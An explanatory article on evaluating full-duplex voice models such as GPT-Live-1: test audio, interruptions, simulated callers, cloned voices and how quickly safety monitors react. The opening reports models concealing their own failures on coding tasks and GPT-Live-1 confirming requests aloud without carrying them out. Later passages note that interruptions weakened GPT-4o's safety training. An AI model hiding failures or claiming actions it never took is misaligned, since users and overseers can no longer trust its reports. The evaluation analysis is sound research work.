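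OpenAI also tested whether the models conceal their own failures. On programming tasks, GPT-Live-1.1 admitted problems more often than its predecessor, while the lighter version, GPT-Live-1.1 Quip, admitted them slightly less often than its predecessor did. When the models had no internet access, Quip did better than its predecessor and GPT-Live-1.1 did worse.

Developers had already noticed a related fault in GPT-Live-1. Diario TI reports that GPT-Live-1 sometimes confirmed a request aloud without passing it to the model meant to carry it out. A test that scored only the spoken reply would count this as a success, so the tester also has to check what the system did.

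### The retirement of Advanced Voice Mode

OpenAI plans to retire Advanced Voice Mode on December 11, 2026, along with Standard voice, an older system that chains separate programs together. McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month*, reports that the company wants a single voice experience built on GPT-Live. OpenAI says that voice use has nearly doubled since GPT-Live's release and that nearly everyone who talks to ChatGPT now uses GPT-Live.

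The retirement is not quite complete. Advanced Voice Mode will continue to handle live video and screen sharing until GPT-Live can do so.

It was already largely impossible to check OpenAI's 2024 results in ChatGPT, because the models behind Advanced Voice Mode had changed since then and OpenAI never released the test audio. After December 11, outside researchers will find it even harder to compare the old voice mode with the new one on the same recordings.

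### What full-duplex models need from test audio

A recorded question is enough to test a model that takes turns, but not GPT-Live-1, which has no fixed turns. It decides many times per second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool, and the right decision depends on what both parties are doing at that moment.

Pauses are the simplest example. Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to* explains that Advanced Voice Mode used silence as its cue to start talking. A system that answers after half a second of silence will cut off anyone who stops for 0.8 seconds to remember a name. Raising the limit to one second solves that problem but delays every answer by another half second. Fluent clips like those OpenAI made in 2024 would rarely trigger these interruptions.

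Overlapping speech is harder to test, because similar sounds can require opposite responses. If a user says "mhm" while the model is speaking, the model should keep talking, because "mhm" is a backchannel, a short signal that the listener is paying attention. If the user says "no, the other one", the model should stop, but if the user says it to a child in the same room, the model should probably keep talking.

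OpenAI reported tests of most of these situations when it released GPT-Live-1 to developers in September 2026:

- pauses, changes of speaker, interruptions and backchannels
- background speech, and remarks the user makes to someone else
- the delay between the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply
- requests that contain hesitations and self-corrections, such as a caller who changes the date halfway through a booking

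On the Full Duplex Bench benchmark, GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1, an earlier OpenAI voice model for developers. For requests with hesitations, OpenAI scored the sequence of tool calls separately from the spoken answer, which should reveal any promised action that the model doesn't carry out.

Separate scores also matter in interruption tests. On a test with 50 real interruptions and 50 backchannels, a model that stops at every sound would handle all the interruptions correctly and none of the backchannels, while a model that never stops would do the reverse. Both would score 50% overall, even though users would find the first exhausting to talk to and couldn't interrupt the second to correct it.

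Speak, a language-teaching company, found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems. This helps people who are searching for a word in a foreign language. But a model could also interrupt less by being slow to answer, so this result, too, needs to be read together with the delay before each reply.

Test audio for a full-duplex model also has to be timed to the model's speech. An interruption must arrive while the model is speaking, and the tester can't know in advance when the model will start or how long it will talk. A recorded interruption that always plays at the twelfth second may land in a silence and become an ordinary question. A program therefore has to detect when the model starts speaking and time the interruption from there, for example by playing it two seconds later. It must also record both sides on the same clock, since a transcript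 doesn't show who was talking over whom.

For longer tests, the developer can simulate the caller as well. OpenAI did this for τ³-Voice Telecom, in which a voice agent helps a customer with a telephone or internet problem. One of OpenAI's reasoning models played the customer and could respond to whatever GPT-Live-1 said. OpenAI doesn't say what voice the customer had.

Simulated callers save even more human time than synthetic questions do. Holding 1,000 five-minute conversations in each of 30 voices would take 2,500 hours, compared with about 83 hours for 1,000 ten-second questions in the same voices. At OpenAI's developer price of $0.05 per minute, GPT-Live-1's side of those conversations would cost $7,500, not counting the second model. Hiring people to talk for that long would cost far more.

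But a simulated conversation loses one of the main advantages of the 2024 method, in which every voice spoke the same words. If GPT-Live-1 misunderstands a caller with one accent in the first exchange, that caller has to repeat the request, and the rest of the conversation differs from those with other callers. The developer can still compare how often callers with each accent get what they want, but will find it harder to tell which word or sound caused a failure. Scripting the caller's words in advance would restore the comparison, but the caller's next line might not fit the model's reply.

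OpenAI also had people talk to the models in matched conversations of 5 to 10 minutes. They strongly preferred both GPT-Live models to Advanced Voice Mode, and judged interruptions and conversational flow as well as overall quality. This is the most direct evidence of how the models work with human speakers, though the comparison was about how pleasant they are to talk to, not how safe they are.

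None of the published safety scores for GPT-Live-1 cover people and the model talking over each other. OpenAI saw signs in 2024 that interruptions weakened GPT-4o's safety training, and interruptions are now a selling point. The red teamers examined "audio-specific perturbations", presumably changes to the sound such as noise or distortion, but OpenAI gives no results for them.

The safeguards' effectiveness also depends on how quickly they react. In ChatGPT, OpenAI's system checks the conversation as it happens and can steer or interrupt an unsafe reply, play a spoken warning or end the call. At an ordinary speaking speed of 150 words per minute, a safeguard that takes two seconds to react lets five words through, which is enough for an insult but not for instructions to build a weapon. A test that gives each finished reply one score doesn't measure how much of it the user would have heard.

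### Other developers

There is much better evidence that others turn written tests into speech than that they clone the voices of their own testers. Mistral published instructions for rewriting questions to be read aloud with its Voxtral model in 2025, which shows that at least one other company prepared text tests in this way. Academic researchers do so routinely, as Wei and colleagues did with their multilingual exam questions and Lin and colleagues did with VERA.

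Researchers also clone real people's voices for tests. Wei and colleagues cloned the voices of three speakers with different accents, and Tuncer and colleagues cloned the voices of people who had read Turkish sentences. None of these speakers were red teamers. Both groups wanted to know how well results carry over from one kind of voice to another.

The table shows what is known about each developer's test audio. "Not stated" means the developer's report does not include the information. "Not checked" means nobody consulted the report for this comparison, so the entry is not evidence either way.

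| Developer and model | Written prompts turned into speech | Preset or cloned voices | People's own speech used | Testers' voices reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o | Yes | Both | Yes, in red teaming | Probably, as clones |
| OpenAI, GPT-Live-1 | Yes | Not stated | Yes, users' recordings and live conversations | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-Realtime-2 and GPT-Live-1.1 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
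| Mistral, Voxtral | Yes | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Google, Gemini Live | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Amazon, Nova Sonic | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Microsoft, Phi-4-multimodal | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Alibaba, Qwen Omni | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Kyutai, Moshi | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
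| Meta and xAI | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

It is therefore unclear how common either practice is among the large developers, and whether any of them copied it from OpenAI. Synthetic test speech is an obvious idea for anyone with a synthesiser and a written benchmark, so several developers could easily have thought of it independently.
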